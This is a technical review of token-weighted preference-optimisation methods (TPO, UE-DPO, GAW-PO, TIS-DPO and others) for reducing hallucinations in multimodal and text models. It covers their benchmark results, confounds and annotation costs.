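$$m=\beta\sum_t\Big(\rho_t^{+}+\log\frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{+}-\beta\sum_t\Big(\rho_t^{-}+\log\frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{-}$$

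The superscripts + and − mark the chosen and rejected responses, and θ and ref show which model supplied the factor. Every log-ratio keeps a weight of 1. The image score is a separate bonus that encourages the policy to depend on the image more than the reference model does.

This bonus pushes about twice as hard on a typical non-visual word as on a typical visual one, although the description suggests that it concentrates on visual words. Before training, nouns and adjectives in the reference answers, which form the visual group, had an average score of 1.83, and other words averaged 0.90. The slope of log *c* for a chosen token is 0.09 at a score of 1.83 and 0.17 at 0.90. A higher score also raises the margin in rejected responses. If a rejected answer mentions a chair that isn't in the image, the ordinary DPO term lowers the probability of "chair", while the bonus rewards a higher logit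 for "chair" with the clear image than with the noisy one.

Because the scores use raw logits, a model can also raise every score without changing any probability, by adding the same constant to the logit of every word when it sees the clear image. After training, the average score had risen by nearly the same amount for nouns and adjectives (3.9) as for other words (4.0), which is what such a shift would produce. But the shift can't be the only change, because the share of attention on the image also rose, from 0.14 to 0.17, and the benchmark results improved.

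Gu and colleagues take the higher scores of nouns and adjectives as evidence that the score measures relevance to the image. This is a sensible first check, but it doesn't test whether the score identifies errors. A word can depend on the image and still be wrong, as when a model misreads a clock. A hallucination that comes from a learned association, such as mentioning a chair because there is a table, may depend on the image very little. The check also puts number words and prepositions in the "other" group, although numbers and positions make up 37% of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected.

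### Emphasising what the model fails to see

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that scores like TPO's favour what the model already sees well. Their method, UE-DPO, looks for words that the image should have supported but didn't. It first finds the word *â* that the model would choose with the noisy image, where habits of language are likely to dominate. It then compares that word with the actual one, using the clear image for both:

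$$u_t=\ell(\hat a_t\mid v,h_t)-\ell(y_t\mid v,h_t)$$

Suppose a chosen answer mentions ships in the distance, but the model would have written "birds" with the noisy image. If "birds" still has a logit of 6 with the clear image and "ships" has 4, *u* is 2, so the model still gives "birds" a higher probability than "ships" when the image is clear.

UE-DPO uses both *s* and *u* to set the weights. In the chosen response, it raises the weights of only the 40% of tokens with the lowest image dependence *s*, from 1 to as much as 1.3 as *u* increases. In the rejected response, it lowers the weights of the 40% with the highest *s* to as little as 0.7. This is meant to teach the model details it misses while preserving what it already recognises correctly. UE-DPO holds the weights fixed during each step, so they directly scale the gradients.

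The method treats the chosen answer as correct. If that answer wrongly mentions ships, *u* will probably be high because the image doesn't support the word, and training will reinforce the error. The signal can't distinguish a true detail that the model missed from a false one that the image contradicts. Zhang and colleagues give a related example, in which the method emphasises "other people" because the model doesn't detect some tiny figures in the background. The phrase is correct, but if the model's vision is too coarse to detect the figures, training could teach it to guess that people are there.

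UE-DPO also changes how strongly it trains the model. It multiplies the policy's log-probability by the weight but leaves the reference model's alone, so the margin doesn't start at 0. With beta at 0.1, for example, ten tokens in the chosen response, each with a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 1.2, give a starting margin of −0.6. Every token in the pair then gets a gradient 29% larger than under DPO, on top of any extra weight. Zhang and colleagues report no run with equal or shuffled weights that would separate the effect of this larger gradient from the effect of weighting some tokens more than others.

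### With and without the human marks

TPO and UE-DPO both use RLHF-V's preference pairs. They discard the marks showing where annotators changed an answer but keep the corrected answers. When trained on these pairs, they can therefore replace the human weighting of tokens but not the human corrections.

Gu and colleagues compared DPO, RLHF-V's method and TPO on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model from 2023. AMBER's yes/no questions are about what an image shows, and the F1 score measures how well the model rejects false suggestions. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 judges whether each of 96 answers contains a hallucination. HallusionBench includes illusions and edited images.

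| Model and training | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 74.3 | 61.5% | 47.2 |
| 7B, DPO | 82.1 | 58.3% | 43.8 |
| 7B, RLHF-V | 78.5 | 60.4% | 48.3 |
| 7B, TPO | 85.0 | 51.0% | 50.2 |
| 13B, untrained | 73.1 | 53.1% | 46.9 |
| 13B, DPO | 86.9 | 51.0% | 50.2 |
| 13B, RLHF-V | 82.3 | 52.1% | 48.3 |
| 13B, TPO | 88.0 | 45.8% | 50.9 |

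TPO beats RLHF-V throughout, but this isn't good evidence that its scores are better than human marks. Plain DPO also beats RLHF-V on AMBER, without any token scores. Gu and colleagues don't say how many pairs the RLHF-V runs used, and they took those runs' settings from the RLHF-V paper instead of matching them to the other runs. A fair test would change only the source of the token weights.

The MMHal-Bench differences are also small in absolute terms. TPO leads RLHF-V by nine answers with the 7B model and six with the 13B model. Yu and colleagues had people check this benchmark because they found GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations on it.

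Gu and colleagues also ran TPO with zero noise steps, so the second image differed from the first only through small losses in file conversion. With the 7B model, this raised HallusionBench accuracy from DPO's 43.8 to 49.4, close to the 50.2 reached with noise, so the noise seems to add little on that benchmark. It does seem to matter on the other two benchmarks, where the zero-noise version was about level with DPO. Reversing the direction of the scores raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate to 64.6%, higher than before training.

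UE-DPO and TPO perform similarly when both train the 7B model on the 5,700 pairs now in the RLHF-V dataset. UE-DPO's AMBER F1 is 85.7 and its MMHal-Bench hallucination rate is 48%, against TPO's 85.0 and 51%. Zhang and colleagues also list a 13B model trained with RLHF-V's own method, but it used only 1,400 pairs, so its weaker results can't show that human corrections are inferior.

On newer models, the gains depend on the benchmark. TPO left Qwen2-VL-7B's AMBER F1 unchanged at about 90, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 18.8%, compared with 28.1% for DPO. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, UE-DPO cut the share of AMBER image descriptions that mention a non-existent object to 14.7%, compared with 22.6% for DPO and 44.4% before training. However, the model's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to caution, as the model says "yes" less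 often even when that is correct.

### Corrections and judgements from other models

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human corrections with corrections from GPT-4. Its method, HA-DPO, starts with 2,000 photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset in which many regions of each image already have written descriptions. The model being trained describes each photograph, and GPT-4 compares its answer with the existing descriptions and corrects any hallucinations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the resulting data human-free, but GPT-4 relies on descriptions that people wrote earlier.

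GPT-4's corrections also changed the style of the answers. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained on them directly, the model learned the difference in style and eventually repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so that both were in GPT-4's style. Human corrections that change only the faulty words largely avoid this problem.

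HA-DPO raises MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 51% to 86% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. The starting figure is close to guessing, so some of this gain may come from learning to answer yes/no questions at all. HA-DPO's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions is smaller.

RLAIF-V, a 2024 project with the same first author as RLHF-V, instead builds its pairs from the judgements of openly available models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHAIR-DPO, which uses an object detector rather than a language-model judge. It samples two answers, detects the objects in the image, and chooses the answer in which a smaller share of the objects mentioned are missing from the image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted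 Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces HDPO, which creates rejected answers by inducing the model to hallucinate. It hides the parts of the image that the model attends to most, lets the model extend a long description past the point where it tends to invent things, or puts a false statement in the question. Most of the chosen answers come from descriptions written by GPT-4V.

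The table compares these sources on AMBER's description task with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three groups measured the untrained model at 34.7% to 35.1%, so their figures should be roughly comparable. Coverage is the share of an image's annotated objects that the description mentions.

| Source of the preference | Training | Pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | – | 34.7–35.1% | 52% |
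| GPT-4 and existing image annotations | HA-DPO | – | 30.9% | 50% |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | DPO | 5,700 | 22.9% | – |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | UE-DPO | 5,700 | 17.4% | – |
| Model judgements (RLAIF-V) | DPO | 16,000 | 13.4% | – |
| Model judgements (RLAIF-V) | UE-DPO | 16,000 | 12.5% | – |
| Object detector | CHAIR-DPO, beta 0.2 | 70,000 | 14.7% | 47% |
| GPT-4V descriptions and induced errors | HDPO | 22,000 | 15.8% | 50% |

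The four rows for RLHF-V and RLAIF-V give the best comparison because Zhang and colleagues ran all of them. Plain DPO trained on model judgements (RLAIF-V) did better than either DPO or UE-DPO trained on human corrections (RLHF-V). On MMHal-Bench, its hallucination rate was 38%, compared with 60% for DPO and 48% for UE-DPO on human corrections. Training without human corrections can therefore match or beat training with them on these benchmarks. But RLAIF-V has almost three times as many pairs as RLHF-V, so the result doesn't show that one model judgement is worth as much as one human correction.

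The gain from UE-DPO's weights was also much larger on human corrections (5.5 points) than on model judgements (0.9 points). The method may work best when the chosen answers are reliable, as human corrections should be. Equally, DPO may have left less room for improvement on the larger, model-judged dataset. Nearly all of the gain came from the weights on chosen responses. Using only the weights on rejected responses reduced hallucinations from 22.9% to 21.7% with human corrections but raised them from 13.4% to 14.1% with model judgements.

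A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. When Compagnoni and colleagues lowered beta from 0.5 to 0.2, hallucinations fell from 18.4% to 14.7%, and coverage fell from 48.7% to 46.6%. REVERSE, another method in their comparison, had the lowest hallucination rate at 10.2%, but mentioned only 26.9% of the objects. Zhang and colleagues report no coverage for this task, so it is unclear whether their models became more accurate, mentioned fewer objects, or both.

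AMBER suits CHAIR-DPO particularly well because the method trains on nearly the same measure that the benchmark reports. A detector that lists object types can't check whether a dog is to the left of a chair or what the dog is doing. Only 41% of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected concern objects, so more than half involve errors that such a detector can't catch.

### What carries over to text

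Scores based on a corrupted image work because one can change the evidence without changing the words. Some text tasks, such as summarisation, allow something similar. One could hide the source document and see which words in the summary become less likely. This would identify words that depend on the source, but some of them could still be wrong, since a misquoted figure also depends on the source.

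A question about the capital of Australia provides no such evidence. Corrupting the question would make both "Canberra" and "Sydney" less likely, since both depend on the word "Australia". Probabilities, log-ratios and attention are available for any text, but when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, the correction still has to come from a person, a reference text or another model that gets the answer right.

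## Do token weights improve training in matched comparisons?

A fair test of token weights changes only how the weight is divided among tokens. The weighted run and the plain DPO run need the same preference pairs, starting model and evaluation, and researchers have to tune plain DPO as carefully as their own method. The average weight must also match, because raising or lowering it changes training even if every token gets the same weight.

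### What the average weight does

Giving every token the same weight *c* has the same effect as multiplying beta by *c*. With beta at 0.1 and weights of 1, the factor σ(−*m*) in the gradient falls to a tenth of its starting value once the summed log-ratios of the two responses differ by 29. With weights of 0.5, they must differ by 59. Halving the weights therefore lets the policy move twice as far from the reference model before training slows. In plain gradient descent, it also halves the size of the first steps, as a lower learning rate would. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, largely cancels this change in step size because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

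Rescaling token weights can require a large change in beta. In an ablation of AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues made the weights in each response add up to 1 instead of averaging 1, and raised beta from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. The training responses average about 360 tokens, so a typical token's multiplier (beta times its weight) barely changed, from 0.005 to about 0.0056. But the average multiplier was now 0.02 in a 100-token response and 0.002 in a 1,000-token response, so the change also shifted weight from long responses to short ones.

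Changing the scale of the weights changes the training loss even if the policy stays the same. Zhao and colleagues rescale Se-DPO's weights partly to stop the network that sets them from lowering the loss this way. Larger weights reduce the loss once the policy ranks a pair correctly, although Zhao and colleagues worry that the network would shrink them towards zero.

The overall scale of the weights complicates some of the theory too. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* that their method, TI-DPO, has a less noisy margin than DPO if the unimportant tokens contribute only noise and have weights below 1. Giving every token a weight of 0.5 also meets that condition. This cuts the noise variance to a quarter but halves the signal, so the comparison between the two responses is no more reliable.

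### GAW-PO on eleven benchmarks

Dutulescu and colleagues ran one of the broader comparisons of token-weighting methods to test their own method, GAW-PO. All runs started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and made one pass through the same 209,000 preference pairs. The eleven benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, programming and factual questions. Most have answers that a program can check, so length or polish alone does not raise the score. The scores are averages over three seeds.

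| Benchmark | Before | DPO | TIS-DPO | TI-DPO | AAO | GAW-PO | GAW-PO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.73 | 6.28 | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.67 | 7.36 | +1.08 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.88 | 8.33 | 8.47 | 8.44 | 7.88 | 7.95 | −0.38 |
| MATH | 67.70 | 68.69 | 69.41 | 69.30 | 68.59 | 70.35 | +1.66 |
| Omega 500 | 11.53 | 12.27 | 12.33 | 12.13 | 11.93 | 11.60 | −0.67 |
| AGI Eval | 58.51 | 60.31 | 60.12 | 59.75 | 59.14 | 61.15 | +0.84 |
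| BBH | 44.40 | 45.45 | 45.33 | 45.13 | 44.87 | 49.81 | +4.36 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.84 | 71.63 | 71.87 | 71.59 | 71.32 | 73.52 | +1.89 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.30 | 21.36 | 21.88 | 21.24 | 20.92 | 24.78 | +3.42 |
| MBPP+ | 56.38 | 56.71 | 57.13 | 56.71 | 56.45 | 57.73 | +1.02 |
| GPQA | 31.47 | 33.26 | 34.08 | 31.55 | 30.88 | 29.76 | −3.50 |
| MMLU | 66.75 | 66.91 | 67.70 | 67.63 | 67.09 | 67.92 | +1.01 |
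| Average | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.34 | 40.91 | 40.52 | 41.99 | +0.97 |

GAW-PO has the highest average score, 0.97 points above DPO. BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, account for 0.71 points of that lead. On the other nine benchmarks, the average lead is 0.33 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scores 3.5 points below DPO and 1.7 points below the model it started from.

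The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.2 points for the difference between two averages, if scores on different benchmarks vary independently. GAW-PO's lead is much larger than that, but TIS-DPO's lead of 0.32 points could easily be due to chance. TI-DPO and AAO score slightly below DPO, although both beat it in their inventors' experiments. Dutulescu and colleagues don't specify whether the three seeds apply to training or only to evaluation. If they apply only to evaluation, the uncertainty is larger than estimated here.

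The methods used different learning rates, however. GAW-PO used 0.00001, five times the rate for DPO, TIS-DPO and AAO and twice the rate for TI-DPO. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO at GAW-PO's higher rate and report that the two methods behaved similarly when beta was large, which includes the 0.1 used in the main comparison. Much of the 0.97-point lead may therefore come from the learning rate.

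### What happens when beta is small

In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with DPO and GAW-PO, using seven values of beta from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO did best at around 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at smaller values, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell, and its best average, 47.82 at 0.002, was higher than DPO's best.

Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 added 5.8 points to GAW-PO's average, which is six times its lead over DPO in the main table. A ranking of methods at a single beta can easily reflect which method happens to suit that beta.

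GAW-PO's weights apply only to rejected tokens and average 0.489, so they cut the total penalty roughly in half. To separate this effect from that of which tokens get more weight, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls with beta at 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table groups the benchmarks by type, with HumanEval+ on its own. It also includes a GAW-PO variant that splits the chosen responses into two clusters by gradient direction and compares rejected tokens with each cluster's average instead of the average over the whole dataset.

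| Benchmarks | Before | GAW-PO | Two clusters | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 23.0 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning (2) | 51.5 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.8 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Other programming (2) | 38.3 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 41.9 | 40.2 |
| Factual questions (2) | 49.1 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 46.60 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

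Equal weights avoid the collapse and achieve about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model. In mathematics they do as well as GAW-PO, so the choice of tokens explains none of the gain there. Overall, choosing tokens by gradient scores 2.09 points higher than equal weights and 3.36 points higher than random weights.

More than half of GAW-PO's lead over equal weights, and more than half of its lead over random weights, comes from the programming benchmark HumanEval+. Scores on that benchmark appear to be unstable at this setting. The two-cluster variant also chooses tokens by gradient but scores almost as low there as equal weights do, while with four clusters the score is back at 75.6. Without HumanEval+, GAW-PO leads equal weights by 1.0 point and random weights by 1.6, and the two-cluster variant has most of the same lead over equal weights. Which tokens get the weight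 still seems to matter, because the differences of 2.8 points on BBH and 2.0 on MMLU are well above the variation between runs.

The controls have two weaknesses. First, GAW-PO's weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so random weights between 0 and 1 vary more than the weights they replace, which could itself harm training. Shuffling GAW-PO's actual weights within each response would avoid this. Second, Dutulescu and colleagues tested the controls only at the beta where GAW-PO did best. Equal weights might do better with a different beta or a different average, so it is unknown how much of the 2.09 points would remain after the same tuning.

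### Credit or regularisation?

Simple algebra helps to explain why equal weights prevent most of the collapse. Let *R*⁺ and *R*⁻ be the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\beta(R^{+}-0.489R^{-})=0.489\,\beta(R^{+}-R^{-})+0.511\,\beta R^{+}$$

The first term is an ordinary DPO margin with a smaller beta. The second rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, regardless of the rejected response's probability. It works much like the fine-tuning term that protected the model's refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment on unsafe requests.

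To see how this limits the damage, suppose the same text occurs in many responses and is always followed by either "therefore" or "so". "Therefore" follows it in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. When beta is very small, σ(−*m*) stays close to one half for most of training, so every pair keeps about the same weight in the gradient.

| Word | Net push under DPO | Net push with rejected weight 0.489 | Where training settles |
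|---|---|---|---|
| therefore | 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.196 = +0.404 | 79% |
| so | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.293 = +0.107 | 21% |

DPO keeps lowering the probability of "so" towards zero, although 40% of the good answers use it. With the lighter penalty, both words have a positive net push. They compete for the same probability, so training settles at 79% and 21%, in proportion to their pushes. The lighter penalty works without identifying which tokens are at fault. It fails only for words that are more than about twice as common in rejected responses as in chosen ones, which are the words training should discourage.

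Most of GAW-PO's stability at small beta therefore comes from regularisation, and token credit adds perhaps one or two points. A more direct test would compare GAW-PO with DPO plus an ordinary fine-tuning term, with both tuned equally. A small beta doesn't always cause a collapse. Huang and colleagues' model improved when they trained AttentionPO with a beta of 0.005, weights averaging 1 on both responses, and a tenth of the learning rate used in Dutulescu and colleagues' sweep. Their data and models were different, but the contrast suggests that the sweep measured the combined effect of a small beta and a high learning rate.

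### Why TIS-DPO gained so little

TIS-DPO with contrastive models trained by DPO cut the share of unsafe responses from 25.6% to 3.3% in its inventors' safety experiment. The same version gained 0.32 points in Dutulescu and colleagues' comparison.

The tasks differ, and safety seems to suit contrasting models unusually well. An error in a proof or a program may depend on particular numbers, and the contrasting models may not detect it if they can't solve the problem. The evaluations also differ, because a safety classifier gives full marks to a model that has learned to refuse, while a mathematics benchmark gives credit only for the right answer.

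But tasks and judges can't be the whole explanation, because TIS-DPO also showed a sizeable gain outside safety in experiments by Yang and colleagues. They tested general abilities with three models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, using six benchmarks that included factual questions, school mathematics and programming. TIS-DPO averaged 61.1, compared with 57.7 for DPO, and the programming score rose from 61.0 to 65.5.

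I think tuning is a more likely cause than the starting model. The small-beta runs improved OLMo 3 by 8 points on the same data, so the model had room to improve, although it may have had less than the much older LLaMA2-7B. In the main comparison, DPO improved it by only 1.2 points. When training changes a model so little, redistributing the change among tokens can't make much difference.

Dutulescu and colleagues also rescaled the weights to a fixed average in each response, which the original method doesn't do. If part of the original safety gain came from stronger training overall or from heavier weights on chosen responses, rescaling would remove that part. Training on the original safety data with and without rescaling would show how much rescaling matters.

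### Other groups' reruns

Several groups have trained each other's methods as baselines. The table gives each method's difference from DPO in the same group's experiments. The sizes of these differences aren't comparable between groups, because Yang and colleagues report averages over six benchmarks, Dutulescu and colleagues report averages over eleven, and Huang and colleagues report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

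| Who ran the test | Token-level DPO | TIS-DPO | TI-DPO | AAO | OTPO | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | −0.7 | +3.4 | – | – | – | TI-DPO, +4.6 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | – | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | – | GAW-PO, +1.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, SFT model | −11.2 | – | −13.6 | – | +0.5 | AttentionPO, −0.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, Instruct model | −12.0 | – | −14.0 | – | +3.2 | AttentionPO, +11.2 |

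TI-DPO has the least consistent results. It ranked first in its inventors' comparison, roughly tied with DPO in the one by Dutulescu and colleagues, and scored far below DPO in the one by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' TI-DPO models scored 9.8 and 37.5 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as before training (9.7 and 36.9), while their DPO models scored 38.3 and 55.3. Such poor scores are more likely due to failed training runs than to badly chosen tokens.

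The scale of the weights may be part of the problem. Yang and colleagues mix gradient scores, which add up to 1 over a response, with a bell-shaped curve that favours the middle positions. With the gradient share set to 0.7, as in both reruns, the printed formula gives tokens in a 300-token response an average weight of about 0.18, nearly 99% of which comes from the curve. Yang and colleagues describe the curve as a distribution, which suggests that it may also be meant to add up to 1. In that case, the average weight would be 1/300. The effective beta is far below its stated value under either reading.

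Dutulescu and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the weights to average 1. They also left out TI-DPO's triplet loss, which Huang and colleagues included. This extra term pulls a newly generated response towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and it could dominate training if the preference term is very small.

Numerical precision also affected the results. Huang and colleagues found that the original TI-DPO setup, which stores the policy's numbers at higher precision than the reference model's, worked much worse than the one they finally used. They tried three learning rates and two values of beta for TI-DPO, only the two values of beta for token-level DPO, and four values of beta for AttentionPO. In the outputs they read, token-level DPO produced more hallucinations than DPO on mathematics and programming questions, while TI-DPO gave simpler and less complete answers.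 They leave the causes to future work.

Token-level DPO produced results much closer to DPO's in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues. It gives every token the same multiplier, so its results provide little evidence about whether token weights help.

Yang and colleagues' ablation supports TI-DPO's weights better than the reruns do. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the full method averaged 60.7 across six categories, compared with 56.6 with equal weights, 55.2 with random weights and 54.0 before training. Removing the triplet loss from the full method lowered its score to 58.3. If the equal weights had the same average as the originals, choosing which tokens to favour added about 4 points. Part of that gain came from a bell-shaped curve that favours the middle of a response regardless of the words there, since removing the curve lowered the score to 58.5.

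TGDPO, which takes its token signal from a separately trained teacher model, has the most consistent record when tested by another group. In Zhao and colleagues' Se-DPO experiments, it beat DPO in all four combinations of model and response ranker, by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard. But Zhao and colleagues took the settings for both methods from the TGDPO paper, so any advantage TGDPO got from its developers' tuning carries over to this comparison. They also didn't report results for TGDPO with equal or shuffled weights, which would show whether the teacher's choice of tokens produced the gains.

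## What annotation is saved, and what is paid instead?

Human preference data can involve three kinds of work: writing or collecting the responses, choosing the better one, and marking or correcting parts of a response. Automatic token weights replace only the marking and correcting. They still require two responses and a person or reward model to judge which is better.

Even this saving is smaller than it looks, because a correction also produces a preference pair without anyone having to sample a second answer or compare the two. A team that drops corrections has to get its pairs and preference judgments another way.

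### What annotators' time buys

Wu and colleagues had the same group of workers do two tasks on the same questions. In about six minutes, a worker could either mark every error in one answer and rewrite it, or compare four answers in all six possible pairs. Each task paid $1.65, or about $16.50 an hour. Marking and rewriting an answer therefore cost the same per question as comparing answers, but six times as much per preference pair.

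In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer annotators take when they mark passages as well as choose between two answers. The annotators read a query, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons, the whole task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer.

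The extra 36 seconds can hardly have covered all the marking, since annotators made about ten highlights per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each. Some of the marking probably replaced thinking that a plain choice would have needed. The highlights were also long, averaging about 79 words, more than a whole corrected answer in RLHF-V (64 words). Marking individual words could take much longer.

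| Work | Material | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | Long answers about a document | 419 s | – |
| Choose, and mark both answers | Long answers about a document | 455 s | – |
| Compare four answers in six pairs | Short factual answers | 6 min | $1.65 |
| Mark one answer and rewrite it | Short factual answers | 6 min | $1.65 |
| Write an answer from scratch | Short factual answers | 15 min | – |
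| Mark errors in one text | Texts generated from data | 129 s | $0.50 |

The last row comes from *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), where annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with the language model o3-mini. Yu and colleagues report no annotation time, pay or annotator agreement for the RLHF-V corrections, so any estimate of their cost must use figures from other tasks.

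People often disagree about which answer is better. On the 100 items that all four of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged, agreement on the better answer had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers won equally often, this would mean that two annotators agreed on about 74% of pairs. Agreement on exact passages was negligible, but the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with another annotator's highlight.

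The workers in Wu and colleagues' study also seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of errors, but they agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better. The group attributes this to the error types having more concrete definitions. Marking errors can therefore be more reliable than choosing the better answer if the units marked are sentences or parts of sentences.

### What the automatic methods add

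How much computing a method needs depends mainly on whether it uses extra trained models. Dutulescu and colleagues report that computing GAW-PO's weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 hours of work by one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), while a full DPO-style training run took about 40. They computed the weights once and reused them in every run.

A rough count of arithmetic operations gives comparable estimates for some other methods. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, which computes probabilities. A DPO step runs the policy forwards and backwards and the reference model forwards, which takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes. One forward pass over the whole dataset should therefore take about a quarter of the 40 hours, or 10 hours.

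| Method | Extra work | Extra GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PORT | Rank probabilities within each batch | Close to 0 |
| ConfPO | Compare probabilities with the response's average | Close to 0 |
| Se-DPO | Compute entropy and train a 65-parameter network | Close to 0 |
| AAO | Compare word embeddings and train a small network | Small |
| OTPO | Solve a transport problem for each pair | Depends on the solver |
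| AttentionPO | Two forward passes per pair | About 20 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | Score each pair under two prompts | About 20 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | Fine-tune two models and score each pair with both | About 50 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | Two DPO runs, then score each pair with both models | About 100 |
| TGDPO | Train a teacher and score each pair with it | About 50 |
| GAW-PO | One backward pass and two directional passes per pair | 63 (measured) |

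The same arithmetic gives about 30 hours for GAW-PO, half the measured figure, so the other estimates could also be too low by a factor of two. TI-DPO needs extra gradient calculations during training, and its triplet loss requires newly generated responses. For images, TPO and UE-DPO must process each answer again with a noisy image.

PORT, ConfPO and Se-DPO update their weights as the policy changes, using probabilities that training mostly computes anyway. Zhu and colleagues designed PORT to avoid an external reward model and an extra backward pass. When built on SimPO, ConfPO doesn't need a forward pass through a reference model. AttentionPO, TIS-DPO and GAW-PO compute their weights before training, so a team can reuse them when it tries other settings. But AttentionPO's and GAW-PO's weights come from a particular starting model, so they must be recomputed if that model changes.

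### Pricing 1,400 corrections

RLHF-V used about 1,400 corrected responses with an average of 2.65 corrected segments each, or about 3,700 segments. If each response takes six minutes, as in Wu and colleagues' task, where the answers were of similar length, the corrections take 140 hours and cost $2,310 at $16.50 an hour. The six minutes is an assumption, since checking a description against a photograph may be faster or slower than checking an answer against text.

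Computing GAW-PO's weights for 200,000 existing pairs would take about 60 GPU-hours. That would cost $180 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $120 at $2, and $600 at $10. The table compares the weights with three kinds of human work. Its last column gives the GPU price at which the weights would cost as much as the human work at $16.50 an hour.

| Human work, 1,400 items | Hours | At $5 an hour | At $16.50 | At $50 | Matching GPU price |
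|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and rewrite an answer (6 min) | 140 | $700 | $2,310 | $7,000 | $38 |
| Mark an answer (129 s) | 50 | $250 | $830 | $2,510 | $14 |
| Add marks to a choice people already make (36 s) | 14 | $70 | $230 | $700 | $3.80 |

Computing the weights is cheaper than commissioning corrections at every wage and GPU price considered here. They would cost the same only if a GPU-hour cost 2.3 times as much as an hour of annotation. But the costs are close if people are already comparing answers and can add coarse marks in 36 seconds. At a wage of $16.50 an hour, these marks cost $230, compared with $180 for GAW-PO's weights and about $290 for TIS-DPO's weights computed with DPO-trained models. At $5 an hour, the marks are cheaper than both.

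These totals cover very different amounts of data. Correcting an answer costs $1.65, while GAW-PO's weights cost less than a tenth of a cent per pair. Correcting one answer in each of the 200,000 pairs would take 20,000 hours and cost $330,000, which is unrealistic for most groups. Having o3-mini mark both answers in every pair would cost about $1,440 at the price in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, if the answers were about as long as the texts in that paper.

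The result also depends on the 200,000 pairs already existing. If people chose between the answers at one pair a minute, the work would take about 3,300 hours and cost $55,000. At CH-Wang and colleagues' 419 seconds per pair, it would cost about $384,000. The cost of the weights is negligible compared with either sum. A reward model can make the choices for much less money, but that saving comes from automating the comparison, with or without token weights.

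Reuse can also change which method is cheaper. At $3 per GPU-hour, preparing GAW-PO's weights for 13 different starting models costs about as much as the 1,400 corrections. The corrections can also be reused for later models, but they may help less if a model makes different mistakes, as RLHF-V's small gain on LLaVA suggests.

### Tuning, prompts and wrong labels

Choosing a method's settings can take more work than computing its weights. TIS-DPO needs limits on its log-ratios and a scale for the exponent. AAO needs two similarity thresholds, or a network to learn them. GAW-PO needs a rule for turning gradient scores into weights. Dutulescu and colleagues used one such rule and left alternatives for future work.

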